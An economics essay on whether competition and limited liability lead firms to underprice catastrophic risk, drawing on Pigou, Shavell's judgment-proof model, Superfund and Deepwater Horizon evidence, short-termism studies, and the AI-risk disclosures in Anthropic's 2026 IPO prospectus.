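# Competition and Catastrophic Risk: Whether Markets Underprice It, and What Restraining Competition Would Do

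## What it means for a market to underprice a catastrophe

Some businesses carry a small chance of doing enormous damage. A chemical plant can poison the town around it, a failing bank can bring down other banks, and a company that trains powerful AI systems may lose control of one or put a weapon within reach of someone who wants it. Each company decides how much to spend on preventing disaster while competitors try to sell a similar product sooner or more cheaply. Economists have argued since at least the 1920s over whether such companies spend enough, and how far competition is to blame when they do not. The answer matters because several proposed remedies, from agreements between competitors to public ownership, restrain competition, which serves the public well in most markets.

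An *externality* is a cost that a decision puts on people who had no part in it. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) describes a person A who sells a service to B and in doing so harms others who have no way to make A pay. For example, rabbits from one man's game preserve overrun his neighbour's land, and factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and adds to everyone's washing. Pigou excluded the losses that competitors inflict on each other by doing better. When new machinery lowers prices, the owners of the old machines lose, but their customers gain at least as much.

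The *expected loss* from an accident is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A *catastrophic risk* is a small chance of a loss so large that the company that caused it could not pay, so the same accident can be catastrophic for a small company but affordable for a large one.

Consider a company with $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safety programme costing $200 million a year would halve the chance, cutting the expected loss by $500 million a year. Counting everyone's gains and costs, the programme is worth $300 million a year more than it costs, so the company should buy it. But the company may not, because its own gain from the programme is far smaller than society's.

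Society spends the right amount on safety when the last dollar cuts the expected loss to everyone by one dollar. This applies Pigou's more general rule that resources do the most good when the last unit yields the same value to society in every use. Society gains by moving a dollar into safety from another use if it would prevent two dollars of expected damage, and by moving a dollar out if that dollar prevents only fifty cents' worth. Let *s* be yearly safety spending, *p(s)* the yearly chance of an accident at that spending, and *D* the damage. The best *s* minimizes *s + p(s)D*, which happens where −*p′(s)D* = 1.

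Suppose the company could repeat its programme, with each further $200 million halving whatever chance remains:

| Safety spending a year | Chance of accident a year | Expected loss a year | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $200 million | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | $700 million |
| $400 million | 1 in 4,000 | $250 million | $650 million |
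| $600 million | 1 in 8,000 | $125 million | $725 million |

A second round of safety spending pays for itself, but a third does not. If the company could buy safety in any amount on the same terms, it would be worth spending up to about $359 million a year, which would cut the chance of an accident to roughly 1 in 3,500. The benchmark therefore includes some risk, because reducing it further would cost more than the expected harm avoided.

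*Underpricing* a risk means acting as if it cost less than its expected loss to everyone. Nobody posts a price for the risk of a $1 trillion accident, so an observer has to infer one from what companies do. A company that turns down the $200 million programme, which would halve the risk, acts as if the total expected loss were less than $400 million a year, when it is actually $1 billion. A whole market underprices the risk when its prices leave out part of the expected loss. Customers then pay too little for the product and buy too much of it, and investors supply money on terms that don't account for the accident.

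This is harder to establish than the arithmetic makes it look. A figure like 1 in 1,000 is usually an estimate, and if the true chance is below 1 in 2,500, the programme would cost more than it saved. A company that declines it may believe the chance is that low, perhaps with good reason. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 billion every year, but many people would prefer the certain loss. For them, the expected loss is only a minimum price for the risk.

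### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who say that markets underprice catastrophe may mean that companies bear too little of the loss, that companies and their investors don't look far enough ahead, or that competition makes either problem worse. Any of these could be true without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

Accident records will rarely settle the matter. A company running a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster has a 97 percent chance of getting through thirty years without one. With the safety programme, the chance would be 98.5 percent. The problem is worse for AI because the systems change faster than evidence about them accumulates. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave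 society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Evidence for or against the three claims therefore has to come mostly from how companies and investors behave before any disaster.

The claim that companies bear too little of the loss comes directly from Pigou. He listed smoke prevention with lighthouses as an investment that returns less to the person paying for it than to society, and a safety programme is the same kind of investment. Self-interested investors compare only private returns. The problem does not depend on fierce competition, because a monopolist with a smoking chimney has no more reason to clean it than a competitive firm does.

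K. William Kapp drew a more radical conclusion from similar facts. In *The Social Costs of Business Enterprise*, the 1963 enlargement of his *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950), he defined social costs as losses that unrestrained economic activity causes to third persons or the general public. He thought these costs were pervasive and avoidable, and that company accounts greatly overstated profits by omitting them. In the example, a reported profit of $700 million a year would become a loss of $300 million if the company had to charge itself the whole expected loss. Berger (2015), in *K. William Kapp's social theory of social costs*, reads the book as a continuation of the socialist calculation debate, the dispute over whether planners could allocate resources rationally without markets. Kapp held that they could, and wanted society to prevent social costs in advance. One can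 accept his case for acting in advance without accepting planning. A government can tax smoke as it is emitted, which was Pigou's kind of remedy, but a company with $10 billion could cover only a small part of the damage after a $1 trillion accident.

If this claim is right, companies that stand to lose more, because they have more assets or face stricter liability law, should take more precautions than otherwise similar companies. It would count against the claim if companies with almost nothing to lose were just as careful, or if companies that bear only a small fraction of the loss regularly spent up to the benchmark, out of conscience or under pressure from their staff.

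Short-termism concerns losses that would fall on the company or its owners, but only rarely or far in the future. Pigou gives the example of a farmer near the end of a lease, who often takes so much out of the land that the yield stays low for years. The farmer is not making a mistake, since the later harvests belong to somebody else. A chief executive who expects to leave in four years is in much the same position, because a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance has only a 0.4 percent chance of happening in that time. Investors may also make real mistakes by neglecting disasters that have not happened lately.

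Share prices that don't move when news reveals a distant danger would support this claim, as would managers who cut safety spending when their pay depends on this year's results. Evidence that investors demand a higher return from companies prone to rare disasters would weigh against it. So would a finding that companies with patient owners are no more careful than the rest. Even a company planning for the next five hundred years would not buy the programme, because it would not count the part of the loss that falls on other people.

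The best-known popular statement of the claim about competition is a blog essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). It collects cases in which competitors end up with a result that none of them wants, and calls them multipolar traps. In one, a garment manufacturer would like to pay his workers better but cannot, because his prices would rise and cheaper rivals would put him out of business. Many of those rivals may be just as well-meaning. In Alexander's general pattern, competitors can sacrifice something they value for an advantage. Those who do so prosper and the others disappear, until everybody's relative position is about what it was before and the thing they valued is gone. Safety fits this pattern, because a company that buys the $200 million programme alone has higher costs than its rivals, whereas if all of them bought it, none would fall behind. Models of racing, where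 arriving first brings a prize, make the same idea precise.

Alexander argues from examples, ranging from arms races to cancer cells, and measures nothing. His conclusion also requires competition so intense that anyone who keeps the value is driven out, and he treats milder competition as a different case. Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, attributes the essay's pessimism to an assumption that people are 100 percent selfish, and suggests trying 95 percent. That objection is fair where companies have money to spare, but companies with none would go bankrupt by keeping the value, however generous their managers were.

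To test the claim, we need to compare cases where competition changes and little else does, such as the same industry before and after new companies enter. If the claim is right, companies should take fewer precautions after the entry. Poor safety in a competitive industry isn't enough to show that competition is to blame, because a monopolist might have skimped just as much. Competition could also worsen either of the other two failings, because thin profits leave a company with less to lose, and a company unsure of surviving the year has little reason to think about the next decade.

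### The case that competition rewards safety

An opposing tradition holds that competition protects people, because customers can leave a company they no longer trust. Adam Smith observed that goldsmiths and physicians earn more partly because people must trust them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this protection holds.

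Suppose that no court will enforce a promise of quality and that buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. A company can then sell shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. By the next round every buyer has heard, and the company loses all its future sales of high-quality goods. But under textbook perfect competition the price just covers the cost of making the good product, so those sales would have earned no profit, and the company cheats.

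A company has a financial reason to stay honest only if the price is above that level. Let *H* be the extra profit an honest company earns each period, *C* the profit from one period of cheating, and *r* the interest rate. The company stays honest only if *C/H* is less than (1 + *r*)/*r*. With a yearly period and an interest rate of 5 percent, cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 years' worth of the extra profit from honesty. At 20 percent, the limit drops to 6 years' worth. A company that cares less about the future is more easily tempted to cheat, so the dispute about short-termism bears on the reputation argument.

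The model is not an argument for monopoly, because new companies can enter freely and buyers themselves hold the price up by distrusting anyone who charges less. Entrants compete away the extra profit by spending on things that lose their value if the company cheats, such as an advertised brand name, so the spending works like a deposit. But the mechanism fails if price competition removes the margin that gave the company something to lose.

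Pigou had noticed a small version of the effect in farming. A tenant known for leaving land in good condition gets his next farm more easily, though Pigou thought tenants signed new leases too rarely for this to matter much. Klein and Leffler likewise find that reputation works best when customers buy often. They add that no premium is high enough to ensure quality if everyone knows when a company will stop doing business. They also find that a company has less reason to be careful if buyers cannot tell its goods from its competitors', because the whole industry then shares the damage. They accept that government standards may be the cheaper safeguard where cheating is very profitable and contracts are hard to write.

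The mechanism works even less well for catastrophes. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers punish a company for what it did to them, but most victims of a $1 trillion accident may never have bought anything from the company and so have no custom to withdraw. The model also assumes that buyers discover every act of cheating within one period. A company that quietly drops its safety programme saves $200 million a year and raises the chance of an accident by 1 in 2,000, and in nearly every year nobody outside the company finds out. If only an accident would reveal the cut, the company's reputation would have to be worth $400 billion, forty times its assets, for the fear of losing it to keep the programme in place. Reputation is a much stronger safeguard where customers share the danger and lapses come to light without a disaster, as with an airline whose passengers read about near misses.

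## Work out how much of the loss the company would pay

Courts can make a company pay strangers for the harm it does them, which damage to its reputation mostly cannot. If victims could always collect in full, the company would bear all the harm its accidents caused and would have as much reason as society to prevent them. But no court can collect more than the company owns. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested, but victims have no claim on their houses or savings. A company that owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause is *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects a company's precautions.

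He starts with an injurer who has $30,000 and faces a judgment of $100,000. Losing the case would cost the injurer $30,000, the same as a $30,000 judgment, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful the injurer is.

A company can pay for damage only up to the value of its assets, *A*. As before, *s* is safety spending, *p(s)* is the chance of an accident and *D* is the damage. The model assumes that the company minimizes its expected costs and faces strict liability, meaning it must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. If *A* is at least as large as *D*, the company minimizes *s + p(s)D*, as society would. If *A* is smaller, it minimizes *s + p(s)A* and stops spending where −*p′(s)A* = 1, short of the social benchmark, −*p′(s)D* = 1. The gap depends on the ratio of *D* to *A*. With $10 billion in assets and a $1 trillion accident, the ratio is 100, so the company turns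 down any safety measure that prevents less than $100 of expected damage per dollar spent.

The $200 million programme prevents $2.50 of expected loss for each dollar spent. It lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 0.0005, which saves the company 0.0005 times $10 billion, or $5 million a year. The company declines the programme because the other $495 million of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it.

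Like the monopolist with the smoking chimney, a monopolist with $10 billion in assets would decline to pay, and so would one with $100 billion. The programme pays for itself only if the company has at least $400 billion to lose, the same sum that its reputation would have to be worth. Monopoly profits could help by giving the owners more to lose, but the profits would have to be enormous.

Shavell proved that under strict liability an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and that beyond some point care rises with assets. If, as before, the company could buy any amount of safety on the programme's terms, it would spend nothing until its assets reached about $289 billion. With assets of $500 billion it would spend $159 million a year, and it would reach the benchmark of $359 million only with the full $1 trillion.

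A negligence rule narrows the gap for some companies, because a company that takes due care isn't liable. If courts set due care at the $359 million benchmark, a company with about $368 billion or more would comply, whereas under strict liability it would spend only some $70 million. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) qualifies Shavell's comparison of the two rules for cases where care costs money, but the correction is small here because the spending is tiny relative to the company's assets. A $10 billion company still wouldn't comply, because ignoring the standard costs it $10 million a year on average, while complying costs $359 million.

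Such a company may also run a business whose costs to society exceed its benefits. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose no more than its $100 million in assets. In the running example, the company gains from operating whenever the business brings in more than $10 million a year before accident costs. Society as a whole gains only if the business brings in more than about $647 million, which is the benchmark safety spending plus the remaining expected loss.

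The company also won't insure voluntarily unless its owners are very averse to risk. Full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion a year, and $990 million of that would pay for damage the company would otherwise leave with its victims. This is one reason some laws, such as the US Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, make cover compulsory.

### Pollution after a court shielded parent companies

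Companies with few assets differ from rich ones in many ways, so comparing their safety records proves little. A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling offers a better test, because it changed how much some companies could lose without changing it for similar companies.

The ruling concerned Superfund, the 1980 law that lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. Many plants belong to subsidiaries, separate companies that a parent company owns. If a subsidiary could not pay, the EPA could sometimes pursue the parent, but regional appeals courts disagreed about when. In seven of eleven regions, a parent could be liable for controlling the subsidiary, or merely for having the power to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court held that a parent pays only if it operated the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form. The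 ruling gave parents in those seven regions protection that parents in the other four largely had already.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared how many pounds of each toxic chemical the two groups of plants reported putting into the ground from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemical, in the same year. After the ruling, the newly shielded plants released 5 to 9 percent more than the others. The increase was about 17 percent for plants whose parents were publicly traded.

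Several other results point to the shield as the cause. Plants without a parent company showed no increase in pollution, which makes a regional slump or a change in local attitudes an unlikely explanation. Output and employment hardly changed, but the shielded plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer of the production process improvements that cut pollution, so they were less careful while producing no more than before. The extra pollution came from subsidiaries with below-median credit scores. Shavell's model predicts this because a parent's shield matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay, though the authors warn that the plants in these smaller groups also differ in other respects.

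The study covers ordinary toxic releases, and a Superfund cleanup costs $43 million on average. Liability was never the only restraint, because another federal law regulated waste at working plants throughout. The emissions data also came from the plants themselves. The study is good evidence that companies take less care when they stand to lose less, but the 5 to 9 percent isn't a reliable estimate for a $1 trillion accident. The effect there could be far larger, since 99 percent of the loss would fall on others, or smaller, if managers who tolerate some extra waste in a landfill would be less willing to risk thousands of deaths.

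As Akey and Appel acknowledge, limited liability has benefits. It lets people spread their savings over many companies without having to watch each one. But Easterbrook and Fischel, whom they cite, noted in 1985 that many of these benefits do not extend to parent companies, which explains why courts have been more willing to make parent companies pay than to make individual shareholders pay.

### Deepwater Horizon and the $75 million cap

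The 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill is a hard case for this argument, because the company paid far more than the law seemed to require. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on April 20, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed for 84 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped the damages owed by a company responsible for an offshore spill at $75 million, with limited exceptions. In an October court filing that denied gross negligence, BP (2010) waived the cap and said it had already paid claims many times over the limit. It had also set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration, according to Claims Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010).

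By July 2016, BP's cumulative charge for Deepwater Horizon had reached $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax (BP, 2016), so lower tax bills offset more than a quarter of the charge. In January 2018, Bousso reported a total of about $65 billion in the Reuters article *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*.

That is more than 800 times the cap, but the comparison exaggerates BP's generosity. The cap never covered the cost of removing the oil, and Ramseur (2012), in *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, noted that BP's running total included cleanup and penalties as well as damages. But the compensation fund alone was more than 250 times the cap. A statutory limit is therefore a poor guide to what a rich company will pay when it has a business to protect and is under government pressure.

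BP could afford to waive its liability cap. Its accounts show equity, meaning assets minus debts, of $102.1 billion at the end of 2009. It sold parts of the business to meet the bill and paid in instalments. *BP Upgraded as Oil Spill Finally Resolved* (Good, 2018) puts the remaining payments at $23 billion over the next 17 years. A company with $10 billion in equity could also have waived the cap, but left most of the bill unpaid. When BP waived its limit, three other companies that shared legal responsibility, Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX, had not expressly waived theirs.

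What BP paid is also weak evidence of what its managers expected to pay, and their precautions depended on that expectation. Jones (2010), the general counsel of an association of US water agencies, argued in *Drill Baby . . . Spill Baby* that the cap contributed to the disaster. That is plausible if the people planning the well thought of $75 million as the worst case for damages. If they knew that BP would end up paying for everything, the cap doesn't explain the disaster, and they more likely misjudged the odds of an accident or didn't think about them. One accident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The cap has barely changed in real terms. The US offshore regulator, BOEM (2014), raised it to $133.65 million, and it later rose to $167.8 million, both times to keep up with inflation.

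### Checks for a particular company

An analyst can judge a real company by taking the worst accident it could plausibly cause and looking for anything that would keep the owners from paying the full cost. The table applies some common limits on what owners pay, one at a time, to the $200 million programme.

| What limits the payment | Most the company would pay | What the programme saves it a year |
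|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 trillion | $500 million |
| The company's assets | $10 billion | $5 million |
| The assets of a subsidiary, with the parent shielded | $500 million | $250,000 |
| A legal cap on the whole loss | $75 million | $37,500 |
| Nobody able to sue | $0 | $0 |

Revenue and headcount are very poor guides to how much of a catastrophic loss a company could pay. So is a long record of settling claims, since those claims came from accidents the company could afford. BP was among the largest companies in the world, and it survived a $65 billion bill. But for a company with BP's $102.1 billion of equity and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident, the programme would save only about $51 million a year, a quarter of its cost, because the equity would cover only about a tenth of the loss.

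Total assets can also overstate what the owners would lose, because lenders have a claim on those assets. If the company in the example had borrowed $6 billion of its $10 billion, its owners would have only $4 billion to lose, and the programme would save them $2 million a year. Total assets can understate the loss too, because owners lose the company's future profits if an accident destroys it, and in a very profitable business those may be worth much more than anything on the balance sheet. Such a company has more reason to be careful than its accounts suggest, even though the lost profits would not compensate victims.

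Then read the law that applies. A cap may exclude some costs, as the one on oil spills did, or lapse if the company was grossly negligent. Expected help from the government works much like a cap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the prospect of a bailout alongside judgment-proofness and competition among the things that distort a company's level of care. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

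How much the company would pay depends partly on which legal entity runs the dangerous operation. A subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production Inc., waived the cap in 2010, while the $102.1 billion figure is for the whole group. The group's money was available then, but in other cases it has not been. Akey and Appel mention Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, leaving the EPA with a fraction of what it had claimed. It therefore helps to check whether the parent has given a guarantee and how much capital the subsidiary holds.

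A company that can afford to compensate its victims may still pay nothing if they cannot prove that it caused the harm. For example, a cancer that appears twenty years after an exposure may have several possible sources, and the company responsible may never be identified. Economists long treated this problem and insolvency as one, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If victims of the $1 trillion accident had an even chance of proving their case, the programme's value to the $10 billion company would fall from $5 million a year to $2.5 million. Better records and monitoring might make the cause easier to prove, but more assets would not.

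Finally, some losses would leave no working court, or no one alive to bring a claim. The threat of damages gives a company no reason to guard against such losses, whatever it owns and whatever the statute provides. The people running the company would probably die too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid the disaster. But that reason is only as strong as their concern for themselves and the people they love, and it doesn't reflect the danger to everyone else.

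## Check whether investors and managers count distant and rare losses

A company that would have to pay for an accident in full may still neglect it because the accident is so far off that nobody now in charge expects to be there, or so unlikely that people treat it as impossible. Distance and rarity are separate problems. The owner of a nuclear reactor faces the distant but almost certain cost of dismantling it. The company in the running example faces a rare loss that isn't distant, since the 1 in 1,000 chance applies this year as much as any other. Paying for its $200 million programme cuts the risk in the same year, so impatience alone would not be a reason to refuse it.

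### What a discount rate does to a distant loss

Companies compare sums of money at different dates by discounting the later ones. A loss of $1 trillion in 30 years counts as about $412 billion today at a rate of 3 percent a year, because $412 billion invested at 3 percent would grow to $1 trillion by then. At 12 percent it counts as only $33 billion. If a company could prevent that loss for certain by spending $100 billion now, it would do so at rates below about 8 percent and refuse at higher rates.

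*A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that chief executives of large US companies wanted new projects to return an average of 12.2 percent a year after inflation, well above what shareholders had historically earned.

A high discount rate is fair for projects such as a new hotel or airline route, whose profits come in good times and vanish in recessions. Investors value money most when they are short of it, so they want extra return from such projects. A reactor's owner must pay to dismantle it whatever the state of the economy, and should discount that cost at close to the rate on safe government bonds. Safety spending may deserve an even lower rate if the disaster it prevents would make most people poorer, because its benefits would then come when people value money most.

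Using the hotel's discount rate for the reactor is a mistake, and companies do make this kind of mistake. *The WACC Fallacy* (Krüger, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) found that companies with several lines of business tend to invest too much in the riskier ones, as if they used a single discount rate for everything.

Owners may also raise the discount rate because the company might not exist in 30 years. If they think it has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, adding about 5 percentage points is sensible for them. But the waste or the weak dam will still be there after the company closes, and other people will bear the losses. This is an externality, though it looks like impatience, so making the owners more patient would not remove it.

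### Managers can sacrifice the future without fooling anyone

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) showed that managers may sacrifice future profits even when investors understand exactly what they are doing. This challenges a common defense of stock markets, which holds that short-termism cannot last because a share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so its price should fall as soon as the company sacrifices them.

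Suppose $100 million of maintenance this year would save $130 million next year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that saving is worth $118 million today, so the company should do the work. But investors see the profit and not the maintenance, and they assume part of any rise in profit will last. Skipping the maintenance raises this year's profit by $100 million, which adds, say, $300 million to the value of the shares, so a manager who cares about today's share price skips it.

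Investors know that managers skip maintenance to raise reported profit, so they subtract $100 million from every company's reported profit before valuing it. If one manager does the maintenance, that company reports $100 million less than the others. Investors still subtract $100 million because they cannot tell that this company is different, and its shares fall by $300 million. So every manager skips the maintenance. Share prices are correct, but every company is worth $18 million less than it would be if the maintenance were done.

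The temptation disappears if managers don't care about the current share price, if investors can see the spending, or if one year's profit doesn't help predict the next year's. It grows when managers fear a takeover or plan to sell shares soon. Safety spending fits the model well because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has trained its operators properly or replaced a worn valve.

### How much of this happens

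*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives. Of these, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 78 percent would give up some of the company's value to keep earnings smooth, although most of those would accept only a small sacrifice. The survey asked what executives would do, so it doesn't show how much value companies actually lost. But it is striking that so many admitted to something their shareholders would presumably dislike.

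*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, assuming that private owners feel less pressure over quarterly results. It reported that the listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts. However, *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns and found that listed companies invest more overall, particularly in research and development. The result seems to depend on the sample and on what counts as investment, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

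*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) comes closest to the question of safety. It matches workplace injury records with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were higher at companies that just met or barely beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The companies that just met or barely beat it also gave their employees heavier workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. A surge in orders might explain the workloads, but it would not explain the cuts, and it would probably have raised profits well past the forecast.

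The effect of short-termism was stronger where injuries had less influence on the company's workers' compensation premiums and the company therefore bore less of their cost. These are ordinary injuries that happen every year, and managers can count them. A manager who accepts more of them to meet a forecast would probably also take a bigger risk of an accident that will almost certainly not happen before the next report, but Caskey and Ozel did not test that.

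Kaplan (2018) doubts that short-termism is a serious problem. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, he points out that critics have warned about it since around 1980, long enough for the predicted harm to appear, yet US corporate profits are near record highs as a share of the economy. He also argues that if listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have earned high returns by funding them, but their returns since about 2000 have not been exceptional.

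This is a strong reply to the claim that short-termism has ruined American business. It is a much weaker reply to worries about catastrophe, because it uses profits as the test. A company that skips precautions against a rare accident will probably go decades without one, and its profits will be higher in each of those years. If other people would bear the loss, even the accident might barely show in the profit figures.

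### Investors overlook some rare losses and overpay to avoid others

Bank shares provide some of the best evidence that investors neglect rare losses. In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Baron and Xiong (2017) studied 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012 and found that bank shares were more likely to crash after bank lending had grown fast relative to the economy. Investors who saw this danger would have demanded higher average returns for holding the shares, but average returns were lower. After the largest 5 percent of lending booms, the predicted return on bank shares over the next three years was 37.3 percentage points below the return on safe short-term investments.

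Hopes of a government rescue might explain why shareholders tolerate danger, but not why they would hold shares they should expect to lose money on. The main weakness of this evidence is that the countries often crashed together, as in the 1930s and 2008, so there are fewer independent cases than a count of 20 countries would imply.

Homebuyers also seem to undercount flood risk. *Unpriced Climate Risk and the Potential Consequences of Overvaluation in US Housing Markets* (Gourevitch et al., 2023) estimates that American homes exposed to flooding are overvalued by a total of $121 billion to $237 billion, depending on the discount rate. The overvaluation is concentrated in coastal counties where sellers need not disclose flood risk and people worry less about climate change. Some buyers evidently don't know the risk. Others may be counting on disaster aid or subsidized insurance, which makes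 a risky house a reasonable purchase for them and shifts the cost to taxpayers.

Sellers of protection against a named disaster usually charge a high price, though. The buyer of a *catastrophe bond* lends money to an insurer at a high interest rate and loses some or all of it if, for example, a hurricane of a given strength hits Florida. In *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, Lane and Mahul (2008) found that investors in these bonds charged about 2.7 times the expected loss over the long run. At that multiple, full cover against the running example's $1 trillion accident would cost $2.7 billion a year, compared with an expected loss of $1 billion, if anyone could sell that much.

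Crash insurance on the stock market has also been expensive. A put option pays out when share prices fall. Bondarenko found in *Why Are Put Options So Expensive?* that buyers of ordinary one-month puts on the S&P 500 lost an average of 39 percent of their money each month between 1987 and 2000, a period that includes the crash of October 1987.

Investors don't always ignore rare losses. The seller of a catastrophe bond has to estimate the chance of a hurricane and defend a price, but the owner of a bank share or a beach house takes on the risk of a rare loss along with the benefits of ownership, and can avoid thinking about it. When judging a particular market, it helps to find out whether anyone has had to quote a price for the disaster in question.

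Even when the price of catastrophe risk is high, companies may be poorly protected against it. In *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, Froot (2001) found that cover against the largest events was expensive and that most insurers bought relatively little of it. He blamed scarce capital and the market power of the firms that sold the cover.

### Interest rates and the end of the world

Markets have particular difficulty pricing the risk that AI kills everyone. The blogger thezvi observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a company's shares and bonds would "perform identically" in that event. An investor would gain nothing from having swapped one for the other, so the chance of extinction should not change their relative price. A contract that paid $1 million on human extinction would be worthless however likely extinction was, because the holder could not collect or spend the money.

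Interest rates could still respond, because they reflect the choice between spending now and spending later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*, an essay they later developed into a research paper. People who think they may soon die have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them far richer. In both cases they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. The standard formula for the interest rate after inflation, with a term for extinction, is

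*r = ρ + γg + h*

where *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4 percent, and a safe promise of $1 trillion in 30 years falls from $412 billion to $308 billion. Growth of 30 percent a year, which some forecasters think advanced AI could bring, would push the rate above 30 percent.

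When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their paper, investors were lending to the US government for 30 years at less than 2 percent above inflation. From this, the paper concluded that investors expected neither an AI boom nor an AI catastrophe within that time. If investors were wrong, someone could profit by betting that rates would rise, provided that other investors became worried before the disaster.

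That last condition is a weak point. If a catastrophe came without warning, the bet would never pay, so investors who feared one would have little reason to make it. They could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and most people don't want to spend thirty years' income in five. Some worries about AI also push rates down, because people who expect AI to take their jobs have good reason to save more.

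In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, this implies that investors came to expect less growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, good or bad. The result is hard to interpret without knowing what investors had expected before each release, since an impressive model can still disappoint. Rates have since moved the other way and were rising in November 2026, according to the news report *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), but heavy borrowing to build data centres would raise them whatever savers thought about extinction.

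The interest-rate test also cannot reliably detect small risks of extinction. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance would add a tenth of a percentage point to the rate, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Yet with about eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight million lives a year. Low rates in 2023 were decent evidence that investors did not expect imminent catastrophe, but almost no evidence about whether they account for a small chance of one.

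### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose the danger to investors in the prospectus for its first sale of shares, published on October 26, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the document at 335 pages. In it Anthropic acknowledged that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said it worked to reduce such risks but that there was "no assurance" it would succeed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported. Investors who read the prospectus before buying shares therefore knew about the risk.

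The law requires a prospectus to describe risks to the investment, so harm to outsiders counts only when it also hurts the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage from Anthropic about models developing too quickly for adequate safety measures. The passage lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm as consequences that "could adversely affect our business". The article also quotes a warning that a serious incident at any leading AI company could cause a public backlash against all of them. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, such shared damage gives each company less reason to be careful.

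A statement that AI "could" cause a catastrophe also gives investors no probability, size or date with which to estimate the loss. They would learn more from what the company spends on prevention. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that an earlier draft of the filing, seen by Reuters, gave no figure for safety research and called the returns on safety investment unclear. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. In Stein's model, managers skimp on the kind of spending that investors cannot see. Anthropic wrote in the draft that building safe systems is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

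Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. The Los Angeles Times commentary treats its warnings as remarkable even for a document that always lists risks. thezvi, who read it closely, argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because the usual standard of candor for a prospectus is so low.

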